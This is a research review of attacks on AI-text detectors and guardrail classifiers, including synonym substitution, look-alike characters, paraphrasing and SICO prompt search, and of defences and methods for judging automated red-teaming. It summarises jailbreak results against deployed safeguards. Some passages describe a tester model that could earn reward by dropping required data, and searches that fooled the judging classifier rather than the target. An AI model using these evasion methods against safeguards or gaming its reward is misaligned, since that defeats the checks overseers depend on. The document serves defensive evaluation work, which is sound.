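The new design seems to account for little of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the original system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design flagged only 0.073% of traffic.

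Outside testers also find large differences between developers. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models and reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed against attacks costing under $300. The cost of an attack does not show how many harmless requests the safeguards block. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that tests whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

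The UK government's AI Security Institute found ways past every system it tested for a December 2025 report. However, Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies attributed such gains mainly to targeted work, such as adding separate classifiers, because more capable models were only slightly harder to attack.

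In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that works against the best-defended systems, so automated search can defeat strong safeguards. The evidence for this comes from attacks on the safeguards themselves, and SICO's results against AI-text detectors add very little.

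## Defences against substitution and rewriting

Developers can defend against these attacks by training a detector on attacked text, cleaning up text before scoring it, proving that no allowed substitution changes a label, or hiding the detector's scores. Most of the evidence on these defences comes from AI-text detectors and sentiment classifiers, so we can infer little from it about guardrail models.

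### Training on attacked text

Lu and colleagues tried the most direct defence against SICO, training a detector on its output. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on 5,000 SICO texts and 5,000 human-written ones, then paired it with the RoBERTa detector that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 text, using the higher of the two detectors' scores for each text.

They kept the two detectors separate because adding SICO text to a single detector's training data made it worse at recognising ordinary AI text. To make the SICO texts, they rewrote GPT-2 output using three SICO-Para prompts, none of which they used in the attack. These are the AUCs of the GPT-2 detector alone, followed by those of the pair:

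| Task | Ordinary AI text | SICO-Para | SICO-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 0.848 → 0.842 | 0.332 → 0.762 | 0.099 → 0.691 |
| Question answering | 0.906 → 0.892 | 0.576 → 0.815 | 0.489 → 0.784 |
| Reviews | 0.952 → 0.949 | 0.264 → 0.782 | 0.619 → 0.834 |

The pair was much better at recognising SICO text and almost as good at recognising ordinary AI text. It was also better at recognising SICO-Gen text, although its training data contained only SICO-Para text, so the new detector must have learned something the two versions have in common. In every task, though, the pair was still worse at recognising SICO text than ordinary AI text.

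Lu and colleagues did not rerun SICO's search with the pair as the proxy detector. An attacker who could query the pair could put its score into SICO's utility formula, and the search would then favour text that both detectors score low. Without this adaptive test, the results show only that the pair recognises text from prompts that SICO had optimised against a different detector. Lu and colleagues expect an arms race, in which each new attack works until the defender has collected enough examples to train on. Training on known attacks may not help against new ones, as with the guardrail models that missed unfamiliar prompts.

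Taking the higher of two scores can also add false alarms. If each detector flags 1% of human texts, the pair flags 1% when both detectors flag the same texts and 2% when they flag entirely different ones. The operator can raise the thresholds to get back to 1%, but each detector then catches fewer AI texts. Lu and colleagues give the pair's results as AUCs, which don't show how much this would reduce detection at a low false-positive rate.

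Taking the higher of two detectors' scores works badly if the scores are on different scales. Suppose one detector gives human essays scores of 0.05 to 0.20 and the other gives them 0.40 to 0.60. If an AI essay scores 0.35 on the first and 0.50 on the second, its combined score is 0.50 and it looks ordinary, even though the first score is well above the human range. An operator can avoid this by converting each score to the share of human texts that score lower on that detector, then taking the higher share.

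### Comparing a text with a cleaned-up copy

*Modeling the Attack* (Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025) introduced perturbation-invariant feature engineering (PIFE), a method of looking for signs that someone has altered a text. PIFE produces a normalised copy of the text and measures how the copy differs from the original. The classifier learns to use these measurements, along with the text itself, to predict whether a person or a model wrote it.

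For example, an attacker might replace both letters "o" in "looks" with Greek letters that look the same. Normalisation changes them back, so the Levenshtein distance between the text before and after normalisation is 2. This distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other. PIFE also compares the two versions' vocabulary, phrases and word order, and uses a sentence encoder to compare their meaning.

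Teja and colleagues used 1,087 human news texts and about 14,000 from 13 language models. They compared PIFE with ordinary adversarial training, which adds attacked AI texts to the training data, using the same base model (ModernBERT) for both. These are the shares of altered AI texts that each caught at 1% false positives:

| Change to the AI texts | Adversarial training | PIFE |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 43.5% | 92.1% |
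| Synonym replacement | 69.6% | 91.5% |
| Mixed word-level changes | 53.3% | 88.7% |
| Paraphrase | 51.2% | 85.4% |
| Mixed sentence-level changes | 48.8% | 82.6% |

With neither defence, ModernBERT caught 94.3% of unaltered AI texts.

PIFE has an advantage on look-alike letters because normalisation produces an obvious difference. Its advantage on synonyms and paraphrases is harder to explain. "The garden appears pretty in spring" has no strange characters or misspellings, so ordinary normalisation would leave it unchanged and every measured difference would be zero. Shill and Nandi tested cleaning on its own and found that it exactly restored 97% of the documents with invisible characters, but none with synonym swaps or paraphrasing. Teja and colleagues describe their normalisation only as a multi-stage process that neutralises common manipulations, so it is unclear what PIFE detects in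 a paraphrase.

PIFE may also treat signs of editing as evidence of AI authorship. The training data for the comparison model included altered AI texts but only unaltered human ones. If PIFE's training data had the same imbalance, the classifier could learn to associate any alteration with AI, even though editing and formatting also introduce odd characters and spacing into human texts.

Shill and Nandi set the threshold of a simple likelihood-based detector to flag 1% of human documents. When they inserted invisible characters into those documents, the detector flagged 98%. Removing the characters before scoring brought the rate back to 1%. But when they replaced their table of 47 look-alike characters with Unicode's much longer list, the clean-up changed 15% of documents that had not been tampered with, up from 3%, and four of nine detectors flagged more human text.

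The 82.6% figure for PIFE is less precise than it looks. The test set held only about 109 human texts, so a threshold at 1% false positives depends on roughly one of them. PIFE also led at 5% false positives, with a detection rate of 91.2% on the same texts, compared with 65.4% for adversarial training. But Teja and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested attacks that learn to minimise the differences PIFE measures. Such an attack would need to produce text that normalisation leaves unchanged, and fluent prose may already meet that requirement.

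A more drastic kind of normalisation is to paraphrase every document before scoring it, so that the attacker doesn't control the final wording. Shill and Nandi tried this on 100 human and 100 AI documents, with five paraphrases of each. Paraphrasing overwrote much of the evidence the detector needed, shrinking the gap between the average Fast-DetectGPT scores of AI and human text from 4.80 to 1.18 and lowering the AUC from 0.95 to 0.81.

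### Proving that no substitution works

A robustness certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a particular text can alter the label a classifier gives it, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search didn't find such a change. Checking every version of a text is rarely practical. If a text has 20 replaceable words with five options each, counting the original word, it has 5²⁰ versions, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. A classifier that scored a million versions per second would need about three years to check them all. Certification methods instead calculate how far the allowed changes could move the classifier's score.

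For a linear classifier, this calculation is exact. Such a classifier gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up, so

lowest possible score = sum, over all positions, of the lowest weight among the words allowed there

Suppose a linear detector flags texts that score above 0.6, and someone wants to disguise "The garden looks lovely in spring". In this invented example, "garden" has a weight of 0.2 and no substitutes. They can replace "looks" (0.4) with "seems" (0.3) or "appears" (0.1), and "lovely" (0.9) with "pretty" (0.5) or "beautiful" (1.0). The other words have zero weight.

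The original sentence scores 1.5. The lowest possible score is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the detector will flag all nine versions. With a threshold of 1.0, there would be no certificate, and the calculation would give a version that escapes detection, "The garden appears pretty in spring". For the text with 20 replaceable words, this method looks up 100 weights instead of scoring 9.5 × 10¹³ versions.

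The shortcut works because each word adds the same amount whatever the other words are. In a neural network, the effect of one swap can depend on another, as in the sentence about the small jug. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) deals with this by applying *interval bound propagation* to text. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the method finds the lowest and highest value of each number among the allowed words. It then calculates the range of values each layer could produce from the ranges in the layer before, ending with the final score. If the whole range for that score is above the threshold, no combination of allowed swaps can change the label.

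The range always contains the true scores but may be much too wide. Suppose a number x lies between 0 and 1, one unit in the network computes 2x, another computes x, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The true result is x, which lies between 0 and 1. Interval bounds treat the two units as independent, so they give a minimum of 0 − 1 = −1 and a maximum of 2 − 0 = 2. This range is three times as wide as the true one, and later layers can widen it further. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds grow exponentially with a network's depth and were too loose to give any result for BERT.

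Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit the network's sensitivity instead. Their growth bound matrix M contains, for every output i and input number j, a ceiling M_ij on how steeply that output can rise or fall as that input changes. If substitutions change the input from x to x′, then

|F_i(x′) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ M_ij × |x′_j − x_j|

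where F_i is the output and the sum runs over all the input numbers j. Suppose a detector has two input numbers with ceilings of 2 and 0.5, and a synonym changes them by 0.1 and 0.2. The score can then move by at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so a text that scored 0.9 still scores at least 0.6.

Bouri and Saoud add the sum of the matrix's entries to the training loss, which makes the network less sensitive to small changes. They tested this on film reviews with a bidirectional LSTM. The PWWS attack cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 89.1% to 0.2%. Accuracy fell from 77.6% to 67.5% for a network trained with interval bounds, and from 89.6% to 76.8% for one trained with growth bounds. Growth bounds therefore gave better protection without reducing accuracy on unaltered reviews, and each pass through the training data took 25 seconds instead of nearly five minutes.

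These results are measured, not proved. Bouri and Saoud also claim a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on film reviews, 16.7 points above interval bounds. Both numbers match their results for the same LSTM under one attack, a particle-swarm search, so the 84.3% seems to be the share of reviews that the network still labelled correctly after that search. Certified accuracy would be the share that the network labels correctly under every allowed substitution, which can only be the same or lower. Their matrix for the LSTM also covers only one step of reading, so a proof for a whole review would have to combine the bounds from every step.

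Neither method covers edits that change the text's length. Both compare the original and altered texts position by position, which works only if each word stays in its place. Adding "really" before "lovely" shifts every later word by one position, so the calculation would compare "lovely" with "really" and "in" with "lovely". Bouri and Saoud acknowledge that their method applies only to fixed-length substitutions, and *S-GBT* (2026), a later growth-bound method, defines the allowed changes in the same way. The certificates therefore don't apply to SICO's sentence-level paraphrases or to text that a model writes from a new prompt.

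Other certificates don't require bounds on the network's inner layers. *CluCERT* (2025) has a classifier label many copies of a text, each with some words randomly replaced by similar ones, and uses the most common label. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes parts of each copy at random instead, which allows its certificate to cover insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. If the classifier gives a share μ of the copies the right label, and p is the chance of deleting any one element, then after r edits that share is at least

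μ − (1 − pʳ)

A copy loses all the edited elements with probability pʳ, and could then equally have come from the original text. With p at 0.9 and μ at 0.95, the share is at least 54% after five edits but could fall to 48% after six. For a classifier with two labels, the certificate therefore covers five edits. It holds only with a stated probability, because *RS-Del* estimates μ from a sample of copies.

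*CERT-ED* (2024) provides a similar guarantee for text classifiers, and *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) covers a limited number of character edits. These certificates can allow changes in length without covering an ordinary rewrite, because paraphrasing an essay can change dozens of words and moving a single word uses two edits.

A certified label can still be wrong, because a certificate proves only that the label is stable under the substitutions it covers. If a detector wrongly flags a student's essay, a certificate for that essay means that no allowed synonym substitution would remove the flag.

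### Hiding the scores

SICO's greedy step, TextFooler and evolutionary searches all compare candidates by score, so an operator can hinder them by restricting access. The operator might return only a label, limit the number of checks per account, or admit only teachers and moderators. Lu and colleagues argue that this option gives defenders the advantage, but they discuss it only briefly and did not test it.

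Restrictions can slow a search down. If a service allowed 50 checks a day, one account would need 32 days to get the 1,600 scores in the earlier example of a word-level round. Returning only labels also gives the search less information per query, but it doesn't rule out every search. The style prompt that Shi and colleagues tested minimises the number of flagged outputs, which an attacker can count from labels alone.

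An attacker can also run SICO's search against one detector and use the resulting prompt to evade another. In Lu and colleagues' tests on academic writing, their RoBERTa detector had an AUC of 0.908 on unaltered AI text. The AUC fell to 0.239 when the search used that detector's own scores, to 0.291 when it used DetectGPT's and to 0.549 when it used GPTZero's. Hiding the RoBERTa detector's scores would therefore have made little difference against an attacker with DetectGPT, but would have kept some protection against one with only GPTZero.

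Attackers have many detectors they can use in place of a hidden one. All nine that Shill and Nandi tested are public, so anyone can run them without a query limit. Secrecy protects a detector better when it works differently from the public ones. For example, RADAR caught nearly all of the SICO text in tests by Zhou and colleagues, whose search was guided by a different kind of detector. But an attacker can search against several kinds at once, so this advantage may not last.

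Defences that hide a detector's scores or limit the number of checks also hinder honest users. A teacher who sees only the label "AI" cannot tell a borderline score from an extreme one, and a limit on checks makes it harder for outside researchers to measure the detector's error rates.

### How detectors stand in 2026

Shill and Nandi's study gives a recent picture of detectors without special defences. Most tests of paraphrasing alter only the AI texts and compare them with untouched human ones. Shill and Nandi also paraphrased the human texts, using DIPPER for both. In the table, the detection rates are at a threshold that flags 1% of untouched human texts, and the AUCs are for unaltered text, then with only the AI texts paraphrased, then with both kinds paraphrased:

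| Detector | AI texts caught: unaltered → paraphrased | AUC: neither / AI only / both | Paraphrased human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% → 68% | 0.85 / 0.93 / 0.81 | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 69% → 59% | 0.83 / 0.91 / 0.73 | 20% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 58% → 53% | 0.76 / 0.91 / 0.74 | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 38% → 26% | 0.72 / 0.85 / 0.66 | 7% |
| Lastde | 41% → 18% | 0.84 / 0.81 / 0.73 | 1% |
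| Log-likelihood | 21% → 6% | 0.75 / 0.69 / 0.67 | 0% |
| Log-Rank | 23% → 7% | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.68 | 0% |
| RADAR | 24% → 21% | 0.87 / 0.86 / 0.79 | 3% |
| RoBERTa | 23% → 19% | 0.72 / 0.81 / 0.65 | 7% |

Binoculars still caught 68% of the AI texts after ordinary paraphrasing, so paraphrasing is now a weak way to evade the best of these detectors. It seems to add detectable traces of its own, and it narrows the range of AI texts' scores. Fewer AI texts then score as low as human ones, which can raise the AUC, but fewer also score high enough to pass a strict threshold.

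The apparent improvements disappear when the human texts are also paraphrased. Binoculars then has an AUC of 0.81, lower than on unaltered text, and flags 14% of the human documents. Whether these are false alarms depends on the rule the detector is meant to enforce, because a person supplied the content but a model produced much of the wording.

Synonym swaps weakened the strongest detectors more than paraphrasing did, reducing Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%. The two trained classifiers had detected few AI texts to begin with and lost less, with RADAR falling from 24% to 16% and RoBERTa from 23% to 17%.

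Performance also varied widely without any attack. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, but its AUC was 0.43 on text generated with some randomness by MPT, an older open model. When Shill and Nandi cut documents to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR's rose from 24% to 74%, but only because it flagged most short texts, including 61% of the human ones. The documents date from 2024, so these figures may not hold for newer language models.

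Rewriting by a model trained to lower detectors' scores is far more effective. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) found that such rewriting left very little AI text detectable at a 1% false positive rate, even by detectors not used in the training. It preserved meaning less well than ordinary paraphrasing, however.

The difference probably comes mostly from feedback. Shill and Nandi ran DIPPER once on each text without consulting a detector, so nothing steered it away from wording that detectors recognise. Training on detector scores rewards a rewriter for avoiding that wording, and the benefit can carry over to other detectors that rely on similar clues. Preserving meaning less strictly may also help, because it gives the rewriter more ways to lower the score. The two studies also used different texts and different versions of some detectors, so the gap between their detection rates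 is only a rough guide to how much the training adds.

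## What the cases imply for automated red-teaming

Anyone designing an automated test has to settle the same points on which the five methods differ:

| Method | What the search changes | Allowed changes | Guiding score | Search rule | Must the meaning stay the same? | What the tester can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words in the text that the classifier reads | Similar words that pass checks on grammar and sentence similarity | The target's score for the correct label | Greedy, starting with the most important words | Yes | Nothing, because each text needs a new search |
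| SICO | The wording of eight examples in a prompt | Synonyms and paraphrases | A proxy detector's scores for the examples and for 32 new texts | Greedy, then accept or reject the whole prompt | Yes, in the examples | The prompt, for one kind of task |
| Style prompt | An instruction and a reference passage | Rewordings of the instruction, and the model's own outputs as passages | The share of outputs that the target flags | Keep the best of five candidates at each step | No, because there is no original text | The prompt |
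| Bayesian red-teaming | Up to three words in an input from a pool | Words that a masked language model finds likely | A judge's score, less a penalty for repetition | Highest expected improvement | No | The inputs that caused failures |
| FLIRT | The examples shown to a tester model | Any prompt that the tester model has written | A judge's score, sometimes with a term for diversity | Queue, stack or scoring rule | No | The prompts that caused failures |

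The table includes the style prompt by Shi and colleagues but not their word attack, which resembles TextFooler.

### The guiding score and the judge

TextFooler, SICO and the style prompt all guide their search with scores from the classifier that the tester wants to fool, or from a stand-in for it. If the target gives an altered text a low enough score, it has missed that text, and the tester only has to check what the text now means. Bayesian red-teaming and FLIRT instead guide their search with a judge's verdict on the target's reply. If the verdict is wrong, the search has found a fault in the judge and possibly none in the target. A tester using either of these methods therefore needs a second judge, not used in the search, to count the successes. FLIRT's loop is still in use, for example as a baseline in *ARES* (2026), where an automated safety classifier was used to choose the prompts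 to feed back.

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false successes. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 questions to the recipe chatbot, and 2% of the replies really do give an oven temperature without a unit. The judge recognises 90% of these faulty replies and wrongly counts 5% of the others as faulty:

| | Replies | Counted as faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty replies | 20 | 18 |
| Sound replies | 980 | 49 |
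| Total | 1,000 | 67 |

The judge classifies 949 of the 1,000 replies correctly, but 49 of the 67 faults it reports are false. The measured fault rate of 6.7% is therefore more than three times the true rate.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can turn round the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give for the expected measured rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

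Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is correct. But when successes are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the FPR. A tester who believed the FPR was 4% would estimate a true rate of 3.1%, and one who believed it was 6% would estimate 0.8%.

A judge's error rates can also differ between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. They also cite a study in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge gave 64% and 36%.

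Searching makes the problem worse because each attempt gives the judge another chance to be wrong. Suppose the tester has 100 cooking topics and tries up to 50 questions on each, stopping at the first reply that the judge counts as faulty. If the attempts are independent and the error rates above apply, the tester would report a fault on 97 topics, but only 26 of those would be real.

A search that learns from its results can do more damage still, because it repeats whatever fools the judge, as in the FLIRT slow cooker example. Something similar happened during the development of Rainbow Teaming, a method that repeatedly alters test prompts and keeps the best. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the method's developers first ranked prompts by how likely a classifier rated the target's reply to be unsafe, and the search found prompts that fooled the classifier instead of the target. They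 switched to a judge that makes comparisons instead of giving scores, which was harder to fool.

The largest human check of this kind is in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). Labellers rated 6,642 replies that five attack methods had drawn from four open models and that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, the labellers agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also states that the number of replies fell as the harm rating rose, which supports the lower figure.

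On these replies, four other automated judges did little better than chance on average. Their accuracy across all replies would be higher, since the sample left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right, but they are unreliable on the replies that decide an attack's success rate. The researchers conclude that many attacks owe part of their reported success to judges' errors. One method in the study can draw up to 10,000 replies to a single request, and another uses a judge's score to guide its search.

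### What counts as a success

TextFooler and SICO are supposed to preserve meaning, so people should check whether the altered text still means what the original did. Research on synonym attacks found that automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for this check. With Bayesian red-teaming and FLIRT, people should instead check whether a user might write the input and whether the reply is the kind of failure being tested for.

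Red-teamers should check a random sample of attempts, including ones the judge rejected. *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers only flagged replies, so it can show how many reported successes were false but not how many real successes the first judge missed.

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of false success in a system that tests guardrails for financial services. The system trains a language model to write tests and rewards it for those that succeed. In one task, the model has to include specified personal data, such as a phone number, in a form that a detector misses. Without a check, the model could earn the reward by leaving the number out or changing a digit, and the detector would be right not to react. The system therefore gives no credit unless the correct number is there. A similar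 check would have rejected the passage whose subject changed from breast cancer to bone cancer.

The other kind of false success occurs when the judge credits an attack that achieved the wrong goal. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a test that aims to get a chocolate-cake recipe. The chatbot gives out someone's email address and phone number instead, and the judge records a success. The leak is a serious fault, but it should be counted separately. They also found real cases in which their judge, the language model Opus 4.8, credited a violation of the target policy that had not occurred. Because they selected these cases for review, the cases don't show how common such errors are.

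If the target returns nothing or the judge's output is unreadable, the system does not count the attempt as a success and excludes it from the training data. Without this rule, a broken connection could look like a weakness in the guardrail.

A test can also count as a success while giving the user nothing new. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes two filters for its automated tester. One rejects tests in which the user's message already contains the forbidden material and only asks for a superficial change such as translation. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

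All these checks depend on a written definition of failure, and published test sets don't always have a sound one. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used to represent forbidden political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break the developer's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A chatbot that answered the two harmless prompts would still have been scored as unsafe.

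### Held-out targets and equal budgets

A SICO prompt is reusable, so its value depends on how well it works against detectors that were not used in the search. The same applies to any test that a developer wants to use on later models. Testers should keep some targets out of the search and report the results for those targets separately. At least one of them should work differently from the target that guided the search, because success against one kind of target may not carry over to another. For example, RADAR caught nearly all the SICO text that evaded the proxy.

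Defenders have a similar reason to hold back whole families of attacks. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends reporting how a system performs against attack families its developers did not use, because a model that refuses one form of a request may have learned only to recognise that form.

Reusability also affects how to count queries. A fair comparison includes the queries a method uses before the first test as well as those it uses on each test. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the two separately. Against Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier method used eight queries per test case and AutoRedTeamer used 14, but the earlier method had already used 60,000 queries before testing, compared with AutoRedTeamer's 82. Over 100 test cases, the totals would be 60,800 for the earlier method and 1,482 for AutoRedTeamer.

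The baseline also needs as many attempts as the new method. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 attempts at each request and the older one had only one. An attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so the comparison is little evidence of which method is better.

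They then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent 160 unaltered requests from another study to an old model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, using settings that made its replies highly varied. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one of the 50 replies as a success. The other study had reported 31% for one reply per request, and 88% for the best of 17 specialised methods with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, but most of that method's apparent advantage over a single reply came from having more attempts.

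### Variety and false alarms

A search that rewards only success tends to repeat itself, so a success rate should be reported with a count of distinct failures. Counting different wordings is a start, but testers could also group the failures by cause. For example, if 40 questions about pies all reveal the same missing unit, the developers have one thing to fix.

Similar tests also carry less statistical information than their number suggests. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research:

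effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 520 prompts in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of prompts is 520 / 1.9, or about 274.

None of the five guiding scores penalises the target for blocking harmless text, so a chatbot that refused every question would look perfect. Whenever developers test with harmful requests, they therefore also need to test with harmless ones, preferably ones that resemble the harmful requests. Liu and colleagues treat excessive refusal as a separate target and score it by whether the chatbot refused. Amazon used FLIRT's loop in a similar way.

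False successes can directly cause false alarms. If the recipe chatbot's developers trained a filter on all 67 reported faults, 49 of the training examples would be sound replies labelled "faulty". The filter would learn to block sound replies, and the next round of red-teaming would record fewer faults.

### Testing again after a fix

Every search adapts to the score it receives, so its result applies to the system as it was during the search. If the developers then add a rule that any reply containing the word "oven" must state the unit, all the old faults disappear, but a new search may soon find that replies about grills and bread machines still leave it out.

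Rerunning old successful attacks after each change is worthwhile because it shows whether a known fault has come back. Only an adaptive test, in which the repaired system's scores guide a new search, can show whether the fix covers more than the known cases. The two detectors that Lu and colleagues trained on SICO text were never tested this way. The new search should have at least as large a budget as the old one, and the tester should know how the fix works, since a determined attacker may find out.

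An adaptive search is only one trial, however many queries it makes. Kaur makes this point about an expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each to the last reply. Repeating the trial requires starting over with a different tester or random seed.

If the search then finds nothing, how strongly that suggests the system is acceptable depends on how much more often the search succeeds against unsafe systems than acceptable ones. In Kaur's example, one procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against an unsafe one. If it still succeeded against 90% of unsafe systems but also against 85% of acceptable ones, it would be only 1.5 times as likely. Testers can estimate the success rate against unsafe systems by running the search on a system with a known fault, such as the version from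 before the fix.

A fixed set of prompts can miss rare failures. If none of 520 independent prompts causes a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such prompts is below 0.57%. But if the true rate were one in 1,000, a test with 520 prompts would still produce no failures 59% of the time.

The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the set. In Kaur's comparison, the prompts in two public test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to ordinary users' messages. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, but nobody has published a large collection of those.

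### What to report, store and disclose

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries for each kind of harm. The entries include the exact number of trials and failures, what counted as one trial, how many replies the tester drew for each prompt, and how the system did on held-out attack families. The template has no entries for the judge's error rates, the query budget or false alarms on harmless text. A report on an automated search needs all three, along with the number of distinct failures and the result of any adaptive test.

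The rate of harmful replies depends on whether it is counted per prompt or per reply. In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts led to a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five replies per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies. Readers can therefore work out the rate per prompt but not the rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience. In a preliminary review of nine documents from developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numerator and denominator for a rate of this kind.

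A report should also describe the instructions that the testers or tester model received. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a language model adapt five real sets of instructions into 45 versions, which they used to generate 22,500 attacks on five open models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Success was lower when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%).

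Each set of instructions either had examples or didn't, so something else in the wording may account for part of these differences. The evidence on the kind of harm named in the instructions is firmer, because the researchers varied it deliberately. The kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as the choice of target model (1.31). A search may therefore find little in some area because of what it was instructed to look for. Feffer and colleagues suggest describing the length, scope, examples and definitions of instructions that would be risky to publish in full.

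Successful tests also help attackers, so developers should restrict access to them, especially to reusable prompts like SICO's. For each stored test, they should record the target's version, the verdicts of the judge and any human checker, and whether they have made a fix. They should also keep some tests out of training so they can use them to check how well the fix works.

Feffer and colleagues offer a workable example of how to handle disclosure. They published shortened examples, withheld the full collection of attacks and replies, and offered it on request to researchers and to safety teams at the affected developers. They also promised to notify the developers of all five models before any release, and they tested only models whose licences or owners allowed it.

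Companies may be less forthcoming about their own products. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) note in *Organization Matters* that reputational risk is a strong reason for an organisation not to disclose red-teaming results. Kaur recommends that developers register their criteria before testing, and that independent bodies keep some test sets private. Both measures would make it harder to leave out an unwelcome result.

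### Human and automated testers

Zhang and colleagues argue for keeping people in charge of red-teaming partly by comparing it with content moderation, where platforms automated much of the work to save money. The automated systems removed images of breastfeeding and missed hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar, while the remaining moderators had to work faster without more support. Zhang and colleagues would prefer tools that introduce new testers to disturbing material gradually, or that write variations on experts' prompts. Their argument is reasonable, but they don't measure how well human or automated red-teaming works.

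Human testing also has weaknesses. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release, which the researchers attribute largely to organisational resistance and inertia. The sample is small and comes from one country, but the findings are a reason not to treat human testing as a gold standard.

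Neither study compared people and programs on the same target, and Feffer and colleagues used no human testers in their simulations. The choice between them therefore has to rest on what each can do. A program can send 20,000 queries and repeat the search with the same budget after every fix, which few teams of people could manage. But all five methods begin with a fixed score, so they can find only failures that the score measures. A human tester might notice that the recipe chatbot recommends an unsafe way to store cooked rice, even though the test was about missing units.

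The cases suggest that people should define the failures, write the first examples, check samples of the results and look for problems that nobody has listed. Programs can then produce variations and rerun the tests. People will still see distressing material, because someone has to read the successful attacks. Feffer and colleagues report that checking their automated attacks exposed them to accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

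### Searching over whole workflows

Some recent systems search over the whole testing procedure instead of the wording of a test. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write several complete testing programs, tries each on a small set of requests, keeps the one with the highest success rate and uses the results to write the next batch. AutoRedTeamer has one agent that reads new research and adds methods to a library, and another that chooses among them by past success and cost. It separately checks for tests that have drifted from the original risk. These systems can explore far more than a search over synonyms, but a judge's verdict still guides them, so they need the same independent judge, held-out targets and equal budgets.

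Yuan and colleagues also scored their results with a second judge, and their system still beat the older methods. They compared the main judge with a majority of human raters as well. When the judge counted a success, the raters agreed 91% of the time, but the judge also counted 25% of the real failures as successes. Agreement was that high only because, as the published figures imply, about 74% of the attempts in that sample had really succeeded. Against a stronger target, where only 2% of attempts succeed, a judge with the same error rates would count about 19 real successes and 245 false ones in every 1,000 attempts.
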